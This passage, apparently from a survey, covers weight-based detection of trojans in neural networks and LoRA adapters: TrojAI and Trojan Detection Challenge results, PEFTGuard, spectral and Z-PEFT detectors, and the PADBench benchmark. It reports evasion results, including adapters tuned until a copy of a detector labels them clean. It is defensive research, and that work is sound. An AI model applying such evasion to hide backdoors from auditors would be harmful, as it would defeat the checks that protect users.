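Round 9 is a more direct test of whether more training models help. It had three language tasks and three architectures, so Huster and colleagues needed nine classifiers, each with only about 23 training models. Many of the classifiers did poorly. After NIST released the test models, Huster and colleagues added them to the training set, which gave each classifier roughly 70 models by the counts in the final report. The average AUC on the holdout set was then 0.77, and the lowest was about 0.6. Question answering was the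 hardest task, particularly with RoBERTa, the most complex of the three architectures. Yet round 15 also used question answering, and there 40 training models per architecture were enough for an AUC of 0.97. The difficulty evidently depends on how the organisers made the models as well as on the task.

The SRI team's permutation-invariant detectors had a similarly wide range of results. With histograms of weights and singular values as input, they scored 0.98 on round 14, 0.88 on round 10, 0.77 on round 9, 0.68 on round 11 and 0.67 on the PDF malware round. The linear classifier scored 0.99 on round 11, which shows that the histograms discarded much of the information in those weights. The SRI team made its detectors ignore the order of both layers and units, hoping they would work on unseen architectures. The team suspects that this invariance was too strong an assumption. Because the test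 set contained only familiar architectures, the leaderboard could show any accuracy lost to the assumption but not any benefit on new architectures.

### Overfitting to the model generator

To find out how specialised the detectors were, the test team took entries from three image classification rounds, held in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021, and ran each on the models from the other two. A joint team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did well on the August models, but its August entries transferred only a little to the December models and poorly to the February ones. A team from ARM and UC San Diego did well in December and poorly on the other two rounds. By February, the Perspecta team had entries that worked well on the August and February models and reasonably on the December ones, while a team led by SRI did well only on the February models. Sharing a task was therefore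 not enough to ensure that a detector transferred. Reese and colleagues present these results as heat maps covering detectors of every kind, so they don't show whether detectors that read weights transferred better or worse than the rest.

The test team also compared scores on the training, test and holdout models of the February round. After a poor first attempt, the Perspecta team submitted three entries that did very well on the training models and badly on the other two sets. Its next entry did worse on the training models but better on the others, and beat the round's target. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams examined had apparently not extracted the test answers through repeated submissions. This comparison can't reveal overfitting to the generator, because the holdout models come from the same generator.

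Some evidence suggests that detectors picked up incidental features of how the test models were generated. A group at Johns Hopkins used software that infers causes from observational data to see which properties of the trojaned models were associated with higher scores. In one image round and one text round, it found a possible link with adversarial training, in which a model learns to withstand small deliberate distortions of its input. The test team had used adversarial training to help the models train well and had not intended it to be related to the trojans. The effect looked small in the image round, but elsewhere in the programme the amount of adversarial training in clean models was sometimes correlated with false alarms.

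A broader analysis of the rounds found that detection accuracy often depended on the models' learning rate, batch size and number of training epochs (passes through the data), and less on which of several well-known architectures they had. This doesn't show that detectors transfer to new architectures, because the analysis concerned variation within each round. The dependence on training settings is more troubling for auditors, who seldom know how someone else trained a model.

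A detector's results can also be sensitive to its own settings. NIST took an ICSI entry to round 10 that had an AUC of 0.987 and varied its settings one at a time. For each setting, it drew 128 values from the range that the team recommended, retrained the detector with each value and applied it to 119 models, which gave 15,232 verdicts per setting. When NIST varied the learning rate, 1,559 of the verdicts (10%) were wrong. The values that caused errors overlapped heavily with those that didn't, so no part of the range was clearly safe. Varying the minimum number of examples needed to split a branch of a decision tree caused only 212 errors (1.4%), and the values that caused them were in a separate part of the range from those that didn't. Competitors can use labelled models to find settings that work, but an auditor can't do this for a new kind of model without labelled examples.

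The quality checks also narrowed what the rounds measured. To enter the question-answering round, a trojaned model had to score above 0.75 on triggered inputs, so the leaderboard didn't test detectors on weak trojans. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later collected models that had failed this check, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4, and ran every team's entries on them. The median drop in AUC was less than 0.05, so the detectors were responding to something other than a reliably working trojan, possibly traces of the poisoned training. This makes them more useful for checking whether someone tampered with a model than for checking whether a trigger works.

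### The language-model rounds

TrojAI held two detection rounds on large language models, both in 2024. The April round had 12 training models and 12 test models. Its trojans linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, which made them easy to expose by running the model. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer". Given only "mercury", the trojaned model always supplied the other two words, because it had seen the phrase so often during fine-tuning. Four teams reached an AUC of 1.0.

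These trojans were also strong, since every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. The Software Engineering Institute tested the same four entries on 12 models whose triggers were all less reliable than that. Performance varied widely and in the worst case dropped to about chance. This differs from the result for question answering, where weak trojans made little difference, but the sample is small.

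For the October round, the test team made the trojans subtler by using a Llama model to write the poisoned training answers, so that the trigger changed the content of a reply instead of just producing a fixed string. One trojaned model answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product, often one it had invented to suit the question. Teams had 11 training models, and NIST tested their detectors on 136 others. The entries had AUCs below 0.6, and their cross-entropies were above 1.0, which is worse than a detector would get by answering 0.5 every time.

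These rounds do not settle whether weight-based detection works on language models. The perfect scores in April were partly due to trojans that could be detected from the models' output. The failure in October could be due to the size of the models, the new kind of trojan, or the number of labelled examples, which was far too small for a classifier like the one Huster and colleagues use. The results that Reese and colleagues tabulate for the ICSI weight reader end with a malware round that came before both language-model rounds.

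### TrojAI's conclusions about weight analysis

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when reference sets are available. In six of seven rounds, the ICSI detector processed all the models in 9 to 50 minutes. Round 13 took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features and computed singular values for many of the weight tensors. Trigger inversion requires a compute-intensive search for each model, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

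They also conclude that weight analysis weakens considerably on large, complex architectures. Comparisons within single datasets support this, but the trend across the programme is harder to interpret because the training sets were shrinking at the same time. The first image round of 2020 came with 1,000 labelled models and the language-model rounds with 11 or 12. This was partly deliberate, as the organisers wanted detectors that could manage with less training data. In the ICSI results on malware classifiers, for example, AUC was 0.99 for PDF models, with 120 labelled models for training, and 0.72 for network-traffic models, which were several hundred times larger and had only 48. When NIST held another network-traffic round with 384 training models, only one team met even a relaxed standard, with an average AUC of 0.81. More examples evidently did not make that task easy, though the 0.72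 and 0.81 come from different detectors.

Reese and colleagues report that the general approach often carried over between domains, but that teams had to do significant work to adapt it. The linear classifier is a partial exception, since Huster and colleagues applied the same procedure to images, text and games. Even so, every round required new classifiers and labelled models to train them.

Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team, which suggests that the teams had found partly different signs of a trojan. But the gains on the test models did not always carry over to the holdout models. Reese and colleagues list as one unsolved problem how to build detectors that work across tasks and architectures without substantial retuning.

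### The Trojan Detection Challenges

In *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2023), Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a separate competition they organised for the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. They wanted to know whether trojans designed to be hard to detect would defeat detectors that do well on ordinary ones. The competition had five tracks, used only image classifiers and drew entries from seventy teams.

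| Track | Task | Measure | Best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Detection | Tell trojaned networks from clean ones | AUC | 0.737 | 0.9998 |
| Target Label Prediction | Name the class that the trojan produces | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Trigger Synthesis | Locate the trigger patch in the image | Overlap with the true patch | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Evasive Trojans | Build trojans that known detectors miss | Highest AUC of three detectors (lower is better) | 0.739 | 0.493 |
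| Final Round | Detect trojans made with a leading evasive method | AUC | 0.603 | 1.000 |

The detection track used 3,000 networks, which the organisers divided evenly into training, validation and test sets. To make the trojans hard to find, they fine-tuned clean networks on poisoned data while keeping the trojaned networks as similar as possible to the clean ones. The baselines were three published detectors that work by running the network, and their AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.74.

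The winning team, Exness, computed simple statistics from each layer's weights and trained simple regression models on these statistics. This worked well on three of the four kinds of network in the competition. Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that such a method succeeded, given how many weights a network has, and suggest that it may be difficult to insert a trojan without a large effect on the parameters.

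In the evasive track, the attackers beat the detectors. The highest AUC among the three detectors was 0.941 on ordinary trojans, 0.739 on the organisers' own evasive trojans, and between 0.493 and 0.542 on the top three teams' trojans. Even the detector trained on the trojans it had to detect did no better than chance. However, the scoring was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the two untrained detectors below an AUC of 0.5, where reversing the scores would beat chance. Mazeika and colleagues found that the leading entries still evaded detection better than the baseline trojans after accounting for this flaw.

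For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to produce trojaned networks that classify handwritten digits. The three baseline detectors had AUCs of 0.49, 0.50 and 0.60. Two teams still detected the trojans with an AUC of 1.000, one of them using a deep network that took the weights directly as input.

These scores have the same limitation as TrojAI's. Teams in the detection track could study labelled networks made by the same method as the test networks, and most winning teams used different techniques for different datasets and architectures. The extra fine-tuning may also have left detectable traces. If the clean networks did not go through a similar second stage of training, a detector could have separated them from the trojaned networks without recognising anything specific to trojans.

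The challenge moved to language models in 2023, and its detection track no longer asked participants to separate trojaned models from clean ones. Participants received models already known to be trojaned, together with the outputs that the trojans produce, and had to find the triggers. A language model contest at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) also supplied trojaned models and asked for the triggers. A weight classifier that only outputs the probability that a model is trojaned could not have competed in either contest. The same is true of another SaTML 2024 competition, which some of the TrojAI researchers entered. It used a single image network with 16 trojans, and the organisers asked 100 people whether they could recognise the triggers that each method recovered.

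## How detectors read adapters

Searching an adapter for a trojan is easier than searching a whole model, because the adapter file contains only what fine-tuning added. But LoRA stores each weight change as two factors, and different pairs of factors can produce the same change, so a detector has to start from the product of the two.

### One update, many pairs of factors

Leaving aside the constant α/r, LoRA's update is ΔW = BA. As Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, point out, any invertible r × r matrix G gives another pair with the same product:

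(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA.

Doubling B and halving A is the simplest case. For a less obvious one, take

B = [2 0; 0 1], A = [2 0; 0 3], G = [1 1; 0 1].

Then

BG = [2 2; 0 1], G⁻¹A = [2 −3; 0 3],

and both pairs multiply out to [4 0; 0 3]. The model behaves identically with either pair. Yet the squared entries of the first factor add up to 5 in the original pair and 9 in the new one, so a detector that measured the size of B would give the two files different scores. Sorting, which helped with shuffled hidden units, doesn't help here, because G can mix columns in any proportion instead of just reordering them.

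*Learning on LoRAs* (Putterman, Lim and colleagues, 2024) compares several inputs for a classifier of adapters. The raw factors are compact, but the classifier has to learn from examples which pairs are equivalent. The multiplied-out product is the same for equivalent pairs and keeps all the information, but it is much larger. The singular values of the product are compact and also the same for equivalent pairs (4 and 3 for either pair above), but they lose information. For example, replacing B with −B negates the update, which can ruin the model, but doesn't change the singular values.

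The ambiguity matters in practice. Han and colleagues trained classifiers on adapters for an image generator to predict facial attributes of the people in each adapter's training images. Three ordinary neural networks given the raw factors had AUCs between 0.49 and 0.61, while a network given the product's singular values and their directions reached 0.90.

The three detectors described below all work from the product BA, but their published formulas leave out α/r, so they don't quite use the effective update. This is harmless when every adapter has the same α and r, but it distorts update sizes when these values vary across a collection. The two detectors that cover DoRA adapters take BA as the update and ignore the separate column lengths.

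### Reading every entry

A language model's attention layers control how much each word draws on the other words in the text. Each layer has four main weight matrices (the query, key, value and output projections), and adapters usually change some or all of them. Sun and colleagues' detector, PEFTGuard, reads the full query and value updates.

1. For each of the L layers, it multiplies out the factors to get ΔW_q and ΔW_v, each with d rows and k columns.
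2. It stacks these matrices into one block of numbers with dimensions 2L × d × k. For Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the block is 64 × 4,096 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion numbers.
3. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across the matrices, condenses the block. Fully connected layers then turn the result into a verdict of clean or trojaned.

The classifier learns its filters from adapters with known labels, so nobody has to specify in advance what a trojan looks like. Sun and colleagues found that accuracy depends heavily on the condensing step. On adapters for sorting news stories, the standard version was 98.3% accurate. Accuracy fell to 50% when they replaced the convolution with plain averaging over regions of the matrix, and to 89.3% when they kept the largest value in each region. Presumably, positive and negative changes cancel in an average, while an unusually large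 entry is preserved when only the largest value is kept.

The dimensions of the block don't depend on the adapter's rank, so one classifier can take adapters of any rank. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

### Five statistics per projection

The detector that reduces each adapter to 20 numbers originally used five. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, the earlier version of their paper, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) added the updates to all four attention projections in layer 21 and computed five statistics from the sum. Adding the matrices can hide a signal because opposite changes in two projections cancel. The revised version computes the same five statistics for each projection separately, giving 20 in total.

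Four of them come from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of the update:

- the leading singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …), which measures the overall size of the update;
- the energy concentration, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …);
- the spectral entropy, H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …). It is zero if one direction accounts for everything and largest if all directions are equally strong.

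The fifth is the kurtosis of the matrix entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose these statistics because they expect a trojan to be a simple rule, "if the trigger appears, give this response", that dominates the update. A trojaned update should then be concentrated in a few directions, with high σ₁, concentration and kurtosis and low entropy. The detector standardises each statistic and combines them into a score by logistic regression. If the scores of clean and trojaned calibration adapters don't overlap, the threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest trojaned score. For example, if those scores are 0.60 and 0.80, the threshold is 0.65. If the scores overlap, the threshold is the one that maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

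The choice of layer 21 came from a comparison of adapters fine-tuned at different depths. Each layer was scored on how well clean and trojaned adapters separate, using a combined measure scaled from 0 to 1 within that comparison. Layers 3 and 9 scored 0.27 and 0.07, while layers 21 and 27 scored 0.79 and 0.74. The strongest statistic varied between base models in the revised version, whereas the earlier version gave kurtosis and energy concentration over 80% of the weight.

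### A spectrum for each attention head

Z-PEFT, a detector from August 2026, reads more of the adapter than the spectral detector but still summarises it. Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, argue that raw entries tempt a classifier to learn the details of one trigger, whereas one summary per projection loses signals confined to a small part of the matrix. They therefore divide each projection by attention head. Heads are parts of an attention layer that work in parallel, and each one has its own rows of the projection matrix. In Llama-2-7B there are 32 heads with 128 rows each. If B_h contains the rows of B that belong to head h, the update to that head is

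ΔW_h = B_h A.

For each head, Z-PEFT records the eight largest singular values and eight summaries of the whole spectrum. The table shows seven of these summaries for two spectra from the first section, which have the same energy but different shapes.

| Summary | Formula | Spectrum (5, 0) | Spectrum (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Σσᵢ² | 25 | 25 |
| ℓ₂ norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ₁ norm | Σσᵢ | 5 | 7 |
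| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² | 1 | 1.56 |
| Spectral entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ | 0 | 0.68 |
| Effective rank | exp(H) | 1 | 1.98 |
| Concentration | σ₁ / Σσᵢ | 1 | 0.57 |

The eighth summary is the excess kurtosis of the singular values σ, E[(σ − μ)⁴] / Var(σ)² − 3, where μ is their mean. The spectral detector computes the kurtosis of the matrix entries instead, so the two detectors' kurtosis values are not comparable.

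Z-PEFT computes these 16 numbers for the query update, the value update and, where their dimensions match, the sum of the two. For Llama-2-7B, that makes 32 layers × 3 updates × 32 heads × 16 numbers, or 49,152 per adapter, about 1/22,000 as many as PEFTGuard reads. A logistic regression on the standardised numbers then classifies the adapter as clean or trojaned.

Multiplying out every update just to find its singular values would be wasteful, and there is a shortcut. A QR decomposition writes a matrix as QR, where the columns of Q have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and R is small. Apply it to B_h and to the transpose of A:

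B_h = Q_b R_b, Aᵀ = Q_a R_a.

The second equation gives A = R_aᵀ Q_aᵀ, and therefore

ΔW_h = B_h A = Q_b (R_b R_aᵀ) Q_aᵀ.

Write M for the small matrix R_b R_aᵀ in the middle, and let its singular value decomposition be M = UΣVᵀ. Substituting it gives

ΔW_h = (Q_b U) Σ (Q_a V)ᵀ.

The columns of Q_b U and Q_a V again have length one and are perpendicular, so this is a singular value decomposition of ΔW_h. The non-zero singular values of the large matrix are exactly those of M, which has at most r rows and r columns. The combined query and value update works the same way, because it is also a product of two thin matrices:

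ΔW_q + ΔW_v = [B_q B_v] [A_q; A_v].

Han and colleagues use the same construction on whole projections and estimate that it takes about (d + k)r² + r³ operations, compared with dkr for the direct route. For a 4,096 × 4,096 projection at rank 16, that is roughly 2 million operations instead of 268 million. At rank 256, the reduction falls to about eightfold.

### PADBench

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a collection of 13,300 adapters, to train and test PEFTGuard. Pitzalis and colleagues use it for Z-PEFT. PADBench consists of groups in which usually one thing varies at a time.

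| Task and base model | What varies | Clean | Trojaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (IMDB), Llama-2-7B | Four attacks | 250 | 1,000 |
| News topics (AG News), Llama-2-7B | Four attacks | 250 | 1,000 |
| Question answering and general instructions, Llama-2-7B | One attack for each task | 500 | 500 |
| Instructions with toxic replies, Llama-2-7B | Five adapter methods | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Same task and model | Five choices of projections | 1,250 | 1,250 |
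| Same task and model | Eight further ranks, from 8 to 2,048 | 400 | 400 |
| Same task | Five other language models | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| RoBERTa (text), ViT (images) and Qwen2-VL (both) | Model and task together | 750 | 750 |

The four attacks on reviews and news differ in their triggers. RIPPLES inserts a rare word such as "cf", and InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence about watching a 3D movie. Syntactic rewrites the text into a particular sentence structure, and StyleBkd rewrites it in a biblical style. The trojaned models always label triggered reviews "positive" and triggered news stories "World". In the toxic-reply group, a sentence mentioning Manchester United triggers toxic output. The adapter methods are LoRA, QLoRA, DoRA, LoRA+ and AdaLoRA. Most groups have rank 256, but the main LoRA+ and AdaLoRA groups have rank 8, so they differ from the LoRA group in rank as well as method.

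Sun and colleagues list some groups whose adapters change the key or output projections. But Pitzalis and colleagues report that PADBench provides only query and value weights, so their results don't cover adapters that change other matrices. Many adapters change such matrices, including those in the large feed-forward layers between the attention layers.

### Results on familiar adapters

Each detector is nearly perfect when its training and test adapters come from the same groups. Sun and colleagues trained a separate PEFTGuard classifier for each group, normally on 400 of the group's 500 adapters, and tested it on the other 100.

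| Detector | Test adapters | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 11 pairs of task and attack, Llama-2-7B | 98.3–100% | 0.984–1.000 |
| PEFTGuard | Five adapter methods | 98.0–100% | 1.000 |
| PEFTGuard | Seven base models | 98.3–100% | 1.000 |
| Spectral detector, 20 numbers | Llama, Qwen and Gemma | 100% | 1.000 |
| Z-PEFT | 23 groups pooled, Llama-2-7B | 97.9% | 0.9986 |
| Z-PEFT | Four other base models | 94–100% | 0.991–1.000 |

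These figures leave some room for error, since a detector that misjudges 3% of adapters would still classify 100 out of 100 correctly about one time in twenty. Z-PEFT's accuracy is also inflated, because Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the true number of trojaned adapters in the test set, which an auditor wouldn't know. This doesn't affect its AUC. Z-PEFT's task was harder in one respect, because a single classifier had to cover all 23 Llama-2-7B groups.

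PEFTGuard needed fewer examples than this set-up suggests. It was 97% accurate with 100 training adapters and made no errors with 200. It also beat four older detectors that run the model or analyse its behaviour. The best of these, MNTD, scored 88% on RoBERTa adapters for movie reviews, where PEFTGuard scored about 98%. On the toxic-reply adapters, MNTD scored 51%.

The spectral detector did much worse on PADBench than on its own benchmark. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained and tested it on the same attack, its AUC was 0.45 for RIPPLES, 0.41 for Syntactic and 0.64 for StyleBkd. This doesn't refute the 100% result, because they used the five-number version without the key and output projections it normally includes. The detector may also have done worse because it reads layer 21, which the adapters in its own benchmark target, whereas a PADBench trojan can spread over all 32 layers.

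An attacker who can train a copy of PEFTGuard can adjust an adapter until the copy classifies it as clean. Sun and colleagues tried this on movie-review adapters, repeatedly adjusting the weights to make them look clean to the copy, and then tested the results on the original detector. At the strongest setting of one method, every trojaned adapter passed as clean. Accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 97%, but the attack success rate fell from 99.9% to 45.5%. At a milder setting, 65% of the adapters passed and the attack success rate was 79%. Sun and colleagues consider the drop a considerable loss for the attacker, though a trigger that works about half the time would be enough for many purposes. Neither the spectral detector nor Z-PEFT has been tested against an attack designed to evade it.

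### Cost

Pitzalis and colleagues timed all three methods on the news adapters, using machines with 56 logical processor cores and about 120 GiB of memory.

| Detector | Training | Checking the test adapters |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | Stopped after 24 hours | 1.22 hours |
| Z-PEFT | 30.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes |
| Spectral detector, five numbers | 1.45 minutes | 0.67 minutes |

PEFTGuard is slow here because its input is large. One Llama-2-7B adapter takes up about 4 GiB once multiplied out, and 850 training adapters would need 3.3 TiB, so the machines had to reload adapters from disk throughout training. They completed almost three passes through the data in 24 hours. With more memory, the gap would be smaller. Z-PEFT's features for the same 850 adapters fit into 164 MiB, and computing them takes nearly all of its checking time. The 20-number spectral detector should take longer than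 the five-number one because it analyses four matrices instead of one, but the timings don't include the 20-number detector.

The largest expense for an auditor may be training the labelled adapters that all three methods need.

### What the classifiers might be learning instead

Like the TrojAI detectors, these classifiers may be picking up side effects of how their examples were made, because adapter weights reveal a lot about their training. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) used the singular values and Frobenius norms of image-generator adapters to estimate how many images were in the training set, with good results for sets of up to 50. Han and colleagues predicted language-model adapters' scores on a set of science questions from the weights alone, and the predictions had a 0.99 correlation with the actual scores. If the trojaned adapters in a benchmark had more data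 or longer training than the clean ones, a detector could score 100% by picking up that difference instead of the trojans. One public collection of Llama and Mistral fine-tunes has such a mismatch, listing two passes through the training data for its clean models and four for its trojaned ones.

PADBench avoids the most obvious differences between clean and trojaned adapters. Sun and colleagues trained both kinds on random samples from the same task dataset, poisoning 5% of the examples for the trojaned ones. The two kinds perform about equally well on ordinary inputs. On movie reviews, for example, the clean adapters average 97.0% and the trojaned groups between 96.0% and 97.3%. Z-PEFT also appears to rely more on the shape of the spectrum than on its size. When Pitzalis and colleagues broke its outputs down by feature, concentration, entropy, kurtosis and the two rank measures contributed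 most, and the norms generally contributed less. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that trojaned updates are just bigger, but the shape of a spectrum can also depend on the training data.

That leaves the content of the poisoned examples. Trojaned adapters in the toxic-reply groups were trained on toxic text, and those for reviews and news were trained on wrong labels. Either could leave a trace in the weights even if the examples contained no trigger. The AdaLoRA group provides some evidence of this. Its trojans work on only 11% of triggered inputs, yet a PEFTGuard classifier trained on that group labelled every test adapter correctly. Like the TrojAI detectors that caught weak question-answering trojans, it must have been responding to something other than a working trojan, perhaps traces of the toxic training text.

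The clean and poisoned adapters differ more in the spectral benchmark. In the earlier version, the 400 clean adapters come from eight datasets, including general instructions, mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The 100 poisoned adapters have either a rare token or a contextual phrase as the trigger, in 1%, 3% or 5% of their training examples. A detector could learn to flag the concentrated update that narrow, repetitive training data produces. It might then misclassify a harmless adapter trained to give one fixed response, such as a standard disclaimer.

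Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues have evidence that part of the signal comes from the trojan itself. They took the strongest direction of the output projection's update in Llama adapters and listed the 20 words or word pieces it most favours. The trojan's response was a variant of "HACK", and they recorded how high such a word ranked in the list, counting 21 if it was absent. The average was 21.0 for clean adapters, 20.35 at 1% poisoning, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%. The response is often visible in the weights at the heavier poisoning rates but almost never at 1%, so the detector's success on lightly poisoned adapters must depend on something else. The detector uses only singular values and the kurtosis of the entries, not these directions.

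Random seeds may also reveal which adapters are trojaned. LoRA training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the finished update can retain traces of its starting point. If all clean adapters shared one seed and all trojaned ones another, a detector that reads every entry could learn to tell the seeds apart. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used separate seeds for their calibration and test adapters, which stops a detector from succeeding by memorising particular starting points. PADBench has a related weakness because it compares all four attacks with the same 250 clean movie-review adapters, and reuses its clean news adapters in the same way. Low false positive rates for all four attacks on one task are therefore closer to one measurement than to four independent ones.

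Better controls would settle much of this. One would be a set of clean adapters trained on the same toxic replies or wrong labels, in the same proportion, but without a trigger. Another would be a set trained on data that pairs the trigger phrase with correct answers. PADBench has neither, and the clean adapters in the spectral benchmark were trained on standard datasets.

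## Transfer across adapter methods, ranks and attacks

A classifier that relies on side effects of how its examples were made should fail when those side effects change. PADBench can be used to test this because its groups of adapters mostly differ in one respect at a time. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard, which takes every entry of the query and value updates as input, on one group and tested it on others. Pitzalis and colleagues usually trained Z-PEFT, which uses a spectrum for each attention head, on all groups but one and tested it on the remaining one.

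### Adapter methods

PADBench's QLoRA, LoRA+, DoRA and AdaLoRA adapters all use Llama-2-7B as the base model and contain the same trojan, which makes the model give toxic replies when a prompt mentions Manchester United.

| Method tested | PEFTGuard trained on LoRA, accuracy | PEFTGuard trained on LoRA, AUC | Z-PEFT trained on the other four methods, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 100% (familiar method) | 1.000 | 0.996 |
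| QLoRA | 100% | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| LoRA+ | 99.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DoRA | 99.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| AdaLoRA | 50.0% | 0.000 | 0.263 |

The successes show less transfer across adapter methods than the number of methods suggests, because both detectors treat QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA adapters as ordinary products BA. Of the five methods, only AdaLoRA builds its low-rank update differently, and both detectors failed on it.

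Both detectors' scores still carried information about which adapters were trojaned, but they tended to rank trojaned adapters below clean ones. If a detector's scores carried no information, its AUC on 50 clean and 50 trojaned adapters would fall between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95% of tests. PEFTGuard's AUC of 0.000 is far outside that range and means that it scored every trojaned adapter below every clean one. Its accuracy of exactly 50% also means that it gave every AdaLoRA adapter the same label, since a threshold between the two groups would have misclassified every adapter. Z-PEFT's reversal is only partial. A trojaned adapter outscored a clean one in 26% of pairs, so reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.737.

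Testing PEFTGuard on one AdaLoRA adapter known to be clean and one known to be trojaned would be enough to reveal its reversal. The same test of Z-PEFT would be misleading about one time in four.

Both detectors reached an AUC of 1.000 on AdaLoRA once their training sets included it. Z-PEFT's result is more informative because a single linear classifier ranked the AdaLoRA adapters correctly along with those of the other four methods. Some weighting of its features therefore works for all five methods, although training without AdaLoRA examples produced one that works for only four.

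### How a feature can change direction

In the made-up example below, a trojan adds one direction of strength 6 to an update, perpendicular to the existing directions. Ordinary training spreads the update over four weak directions in format A but produces one strong direction in format B.

| Adapter | Singular values | Concentration | Stable rank | Size (Frobenius norm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format A, clean | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.25 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
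| Format A, trojaned | 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.43 | 1.44 | 7.2 |
| Format B, clean | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Format B, trojaned | 10, 6 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 11.7 |

The trojan is the same in both formats. In format A it is the strongest direction in the update, so it raises concentration and lowers stable rank. In format B it adds a second, weaker direction, which has the opposite effect on both measures. A detector trained on format A would treat high concentration as a sign of a trojan. With a threshold of 0.34, it would flag both format B adapters and give the clean one the higher score. The trojaned adapter is larger than the clean one in both formats, but a size threshold halfway between the two format A adapters would still flag the clean format B adapter.

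We don't know whether AdaLoRA resembles format B. When Pitzalis and colleagues included AdaLoRA in the training set, stable rank contributed most to the verdicts on AdaLoRA adapters, whereas concentration and kurtosis contributed most for the rare-word attack RIPPLES. This is consistent with a trojan changing the spectrum differently in AdaLoRA. It doesn't show which feature misled the detector trained without AdaLoRA, and it is only weak evidence about PEFTGuard, which doesn't compute singular values.

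### Possible causes of the AdaLoRA reversal

Sun et al. and Pitzalis et al. both suspect AdaLoRA's adaptive rank. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2023) describes a training procedure with four main parts.

1. In the update PΛQ, P and Q start with random numbers and Λ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first.
2. A penalty, ‖PᵀP − I‖² + ‖QQᵀ − I‖², pushes the columns of P and the rows of Q towards length one and right angles to each other. The entries of Λ then approximate the update's singular values, apart from their signs.
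3. At each step, the procedure estimates how much each direction matters to the training loss.
4. It keeps the most important directions across the whole model and sets the other entries of Λ to zero. The number it keeps shrinks during training. A dropped direction can come back, because its columns and rows remain in P and Q.

Some matrices can therefore end up with many directions and others with very few, while plain LoRA gives each the same number. This could well change what a trojan does to the spectrum. But the pruning may not have happened in PADBench. According to the *PEFT documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used adapter library, a training script must call the budget-update function at every step. Sun and colleagues don't say whether their script did. If they used this library without the call, the adapters kept a fixed rank, and adaptive rank can't be the cause.

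Low rank alone is not the cause either. The AdaLoRA adapters have rank 8, while PEFTGuard was trained on adapters of rank 256. But the LoRA+ adapters also have rank 8, and PEFTGuard handled them well.

A difference in scale could explain the results for PEFTGuard, which passes raw entries through a nonlinear network and might rank adapters differently if all the entries were much smaller. It is a poor explanation for Z-PEFT, which relies mainly on the shape of the spectrum, because multiplying a whole update by a constant doesn't change that shape.

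The parameterisation could matter even without pruning. LoRA does not keep its components orthogonal, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey of LoRA variants, notes that they can therefore interact through correlated directions. AdaLoRA's penalty discourages this, which could make an update less likely to concentrate in one dominant direction, the pattern that a spectral detector learns to associate with a trojan.

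The training recipe may also be responsible. The trigger works only 11% of the time in the AdaLoRA group, compared with 64% for LoRA+ and 59% for plain LoRA at the same rank. A weak trojan should push the AUC towards 0.5, not to 0. But the low success rate may mean that all the AdaLoRA adapters, including the clean ones, learned less from their data than the others did, perhaps because of an unsuitable learning rate. PADBench has no AdaLoRA adapters with a reliable trojan, so its data can't separate the effect of the method from that of weak training.

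An experiment could separate these causes by training clean and trojaned adapters on the same data and changing one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | Change | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Multiply the existing AdaLoRA updates until they match LoRA updates in size | The order becomes correct without retraining |
| Adaptive rank | Train AdaLoRA at a fixed rank of 8, with no pruning | The order becomes correct |
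| Orthogonality | Keep the pruning and remove the penalty | The order becomes correct |
| Weak training | Raise the learning rate or train longer, until the trigger works about as often as in LoRA+ | The order becomes correct |

The rescaling test can use the existing adapters. The other tests need new ones, ideally in every combination, because two causes may act together. Other published adapter methods would provide a further check. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, SoRA removes the orthogonality constraints, while PoLAR and StelLA impose orthogonality and leave the middle matrix unconstrained. PADBench contains none of the three, so neither detector has been tested on them.

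### Ranks

Detectors work nearly as well on LoRA adapters of ranks they weren't trained on. This held for PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues trained at rank 256 only, and for Z-PEFT, which Pitzalis and colleagues trained on every rank except the one tested.

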